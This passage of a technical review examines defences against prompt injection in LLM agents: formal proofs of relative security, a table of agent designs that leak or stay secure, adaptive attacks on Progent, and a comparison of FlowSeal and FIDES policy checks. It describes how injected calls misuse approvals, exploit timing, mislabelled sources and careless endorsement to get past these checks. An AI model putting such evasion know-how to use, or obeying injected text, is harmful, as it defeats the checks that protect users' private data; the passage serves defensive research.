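The main result, the fence theorem, concerns an agent that, on first reading untrusted text, permanently loses every tool an injection could call. Dongol proves that any such agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, as long as each injection makes a single call and the attacker sees only the contents and order of messages. LOMAC applied much the same rule by demoting a process that had read a low-integrity file.

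Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small agents in Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker. These are some of the verdicts.

| Agent | What it does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky Summariser | Reads an account number and an email, and can fetch web pages throughout | Leaks |
| Fenced Summariser | Does the same, but loses web access on reading the email | Secure |
| Late Fence | Reads an email, reads a secret, then gives up its sending tool | Leaks |
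| Middle Fence | Reads an email, gives up its sending tool, then reads a secret | Leaks what was already in memory |
| Early Fence | Gives up its sending tool before reading any email | Secure |
| Meeting Reply | Sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting | Secure for the one injection tested |
| Reset Code | Does the same, but also holds a private reset code | Leaks |
| Tool Approval | Asks the user to approve the next use of the sending tool | Leaks |
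| Call Approval | Asks the user to approve the exact message | Secure unless the attacker can see timing |

In the approval agents, it matters what the user approves. In Tool Approval, the user approves a reply, but an injected call uses that approval to send something else. The monitor then refuses the real reply because the approval has already been used. Approving the exact message prevents this. A small timing leak remains, because if the private data happen to equal the approved reply, an injected call succeeds and the reply arrives one step early.

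Meeting Reply is secure even though the model obeys an injection. A stranger can get the calendar by telling the agent to send it, but an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same calendar. Dongol acknowledges that sending it without a meeting request violates what the user authorised.

Relative security can also allow a task to disclose more than it was meant to. Suppose a service tells a stranger whether one guess at a secret is right, and an injection makes it send the whole secret. An honest answer reveals only one bit, but sending the whole secret doesn't count as a new leak under the definition, because for any two secrets, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol defines a stricter, uniform version for such cases, in which the inputs to the reference may not depend on the secret.

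The verdicts also don't measure lost work, because the reference runs under the same checks and loses the same abilities. In the three-email task, removing the sending tool when the stranger's email arrives would stop the summary from reaching the manager. The agent would still count as secure, as would one that refuses every call.

The proofs cover only agents that fix a plan before reading untrusted text, as CaMeL does. They don't cover FIDES or ordinary agent loops, where the model chooses each tool call as it goes. They also exclude injections that cause an action without revealing anything, so if a stranger's injected text makes the agent add an unwanted calendar entry, that doesn't count as a failure.

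Even for agents with a fixed plan, the guarantee depends on the software around the agent. The checks must cover every tool call and every read, a refused call must have no visible effect, and a new session must clear everything the model retained from untrusted text. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders can't count as a trusted source.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Unlike a benchmark, which tests only a fixed set of attacks, a proof covers every attacker within its assumptions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that most evidence for defences outside the model comes from fixed benchmarks. Defences inside the model or at its input had also looked strong on such benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues then attacked twelve of them using knowledge of how each worked, and their attacks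 succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most.

Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs on paper, including the dual-model pattern, CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS, but ran attacks against only Progent. Progent uses a list of permissions instead of trust labels, so the experiment didn't test labels.

In tests on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it, averaged over three runs. An attack written by hand with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6 percent of the time.

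The lower figure does not show that knowing the defence makes an attacker weaker. Narisetty and colleagues used a single hand-written template and did not try automatic optimisation with access to the model's internals. A small model may also fail to carry out a planted instruction that a stronger one would complete, which leaves the defence fewer attacks to stop. They conclude that the result fits the idea that fixed checks outside the model are harder to beat, but doesn't establish it.

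Label checks may hold up better than a model's own resistance, because repeated attempts don't change a correct label. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test in which attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7 percent of the time after one attempt and 63.0 percent after a hundred. Against label checks, an attacker who knows the policy would instead look for a harmful call that it permits, or a source labelled as trusted. Zero successes on AgentDojo reveal little about whether such an attacker would succeed, because the labels there were chosen to match the attacks.

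### FlowSeal and who enforces the policy in FIDES

In an adversarial test, it matters whether an attacker can persuade the agent to skip the check. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, argue that privacy defences fail when a model has to recognise a risky request before any protection starts. Their system, FlowSeal, puts the check in a program that intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something.

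Attacks that contain no planted instructions support the argument. In one, the attacker presents a request for private information as joint work on a shared document. In another, the attacker draws conclusions from what an agent leaves unchanged. Against a defence that describes a strict consent procedure in the model's prompt, the new attacks obtained 43.8 to 75.6 percent of the private items, compared with 1.9 to 3.0 percent for older attacks. In FlowSeal's tests, the leak rate was between 0 and 3.3 percent.

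This criticism does not apply to FIDES. In the algorithm that Costa and colleagues print, the model only proposes a call. Ordinary code then checks the call against the policy on the line before the tool runs and aborts if the check fails. The model cannot skip that line. Their experiment also separates the effect of the check from the model's judgement, because the same planner allowed 21 genuine injections with the check off and none with it on.

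In FIDES, the model decides which calls to propose, which variables to open and what to ask the quarantined model. Those decisions affect whether the agent completes its task. They can also affect security where the policy leaves the choice to the model, for instance when a planner changes a password based on the few fields it can see. But code computes the resulting labels and runs the check in every case.

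FlowSeal relies on a model more than FIDES does. It uses a model to compare a proposed message with a protected record and decide whether the message reveals the record. Shim and colleagues limit the risk by calling that model every time and keeping the agent's conversation out of its input, so an attacker can't prevent the comparison. But the comparison can still be wrong, and their proof that private data can't flow to a less protected destination depends on it being correct.

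Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection, which is the main concern of FIDES. All five of their baselines were defences written into prompts, and they did not run FIDES against their attacks. The reader lists in FIDES should stop an agent from writing a private record to a shared page that an outsider can read. The attack that leaks information through what the agent leaves unchanged is an implicit flow, which explicit secrecy does not cover. Labelling the whole conversation would probably still stop this attack, because the system would refuse every edit to the shared page once the agent had read the private records.

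### What every proof takes for granted

The theorems hold even if the email is deceptive or the model behaves unreasonably, but they depend on decisions that people make beforehand. The three-email task can still go wrong in four ways that the proofs don't rule out.

| What goes wrong | Example | Why the check allows it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong source label | The mail system marks the stranger's email as a colleague's | The context is trusted |
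| A trusted source that is mistaken | A colleague gives the wrong day for the meeting | The colleague's email is trusted |
| False content in a permitted message | The stranger's email gets the model to leave a colleague's email out of the summary | The policy allows an untrusted message body |
| Careless endorsement | The user endorses the stranger's email without noticing a planted sentence | The email is now trusted |

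The assumption that source labels are correct is the easiest to get wrong. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that an attacker may trick a user into pasting untrusted text, which then arrives in a trusted message. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email's list of readers can also be wrong, because people may have shared the email more widely than its addresses show.

Costa and colleagues also suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a prompt-injection detector has cleared it. The later checks would run as before, but the guarantee would be no more reliable than the detector. They warn against relying too much on such upgrades.

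Mistakes in trusted data are a different problem, because the labels are correct. Non-interference for integrity means that untrusted text didn't influence a trusted result, but the result can still be false. Costa and colleagues note that a model can also misread the user's request or make an unnecessary call when all its data are trusted. A policy that requires a trusted context would allow those calls.

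A false summary gets through because the policy for sending mail checks only who receives it and who chose to send it. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require a trusted message body, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of a stranger's email.

Careless endorsement is harder to limit, because an agent often needs some untrusted value to do its job. Garby and colleagues suggest letting a program endorse only values from a fixed list. This limits a stranger's influence as the typed answers in FIDES do, and it also works only if every choice is harmless. They also describe a restriction that prevents endorsed text from producing code that makes further endorsements.
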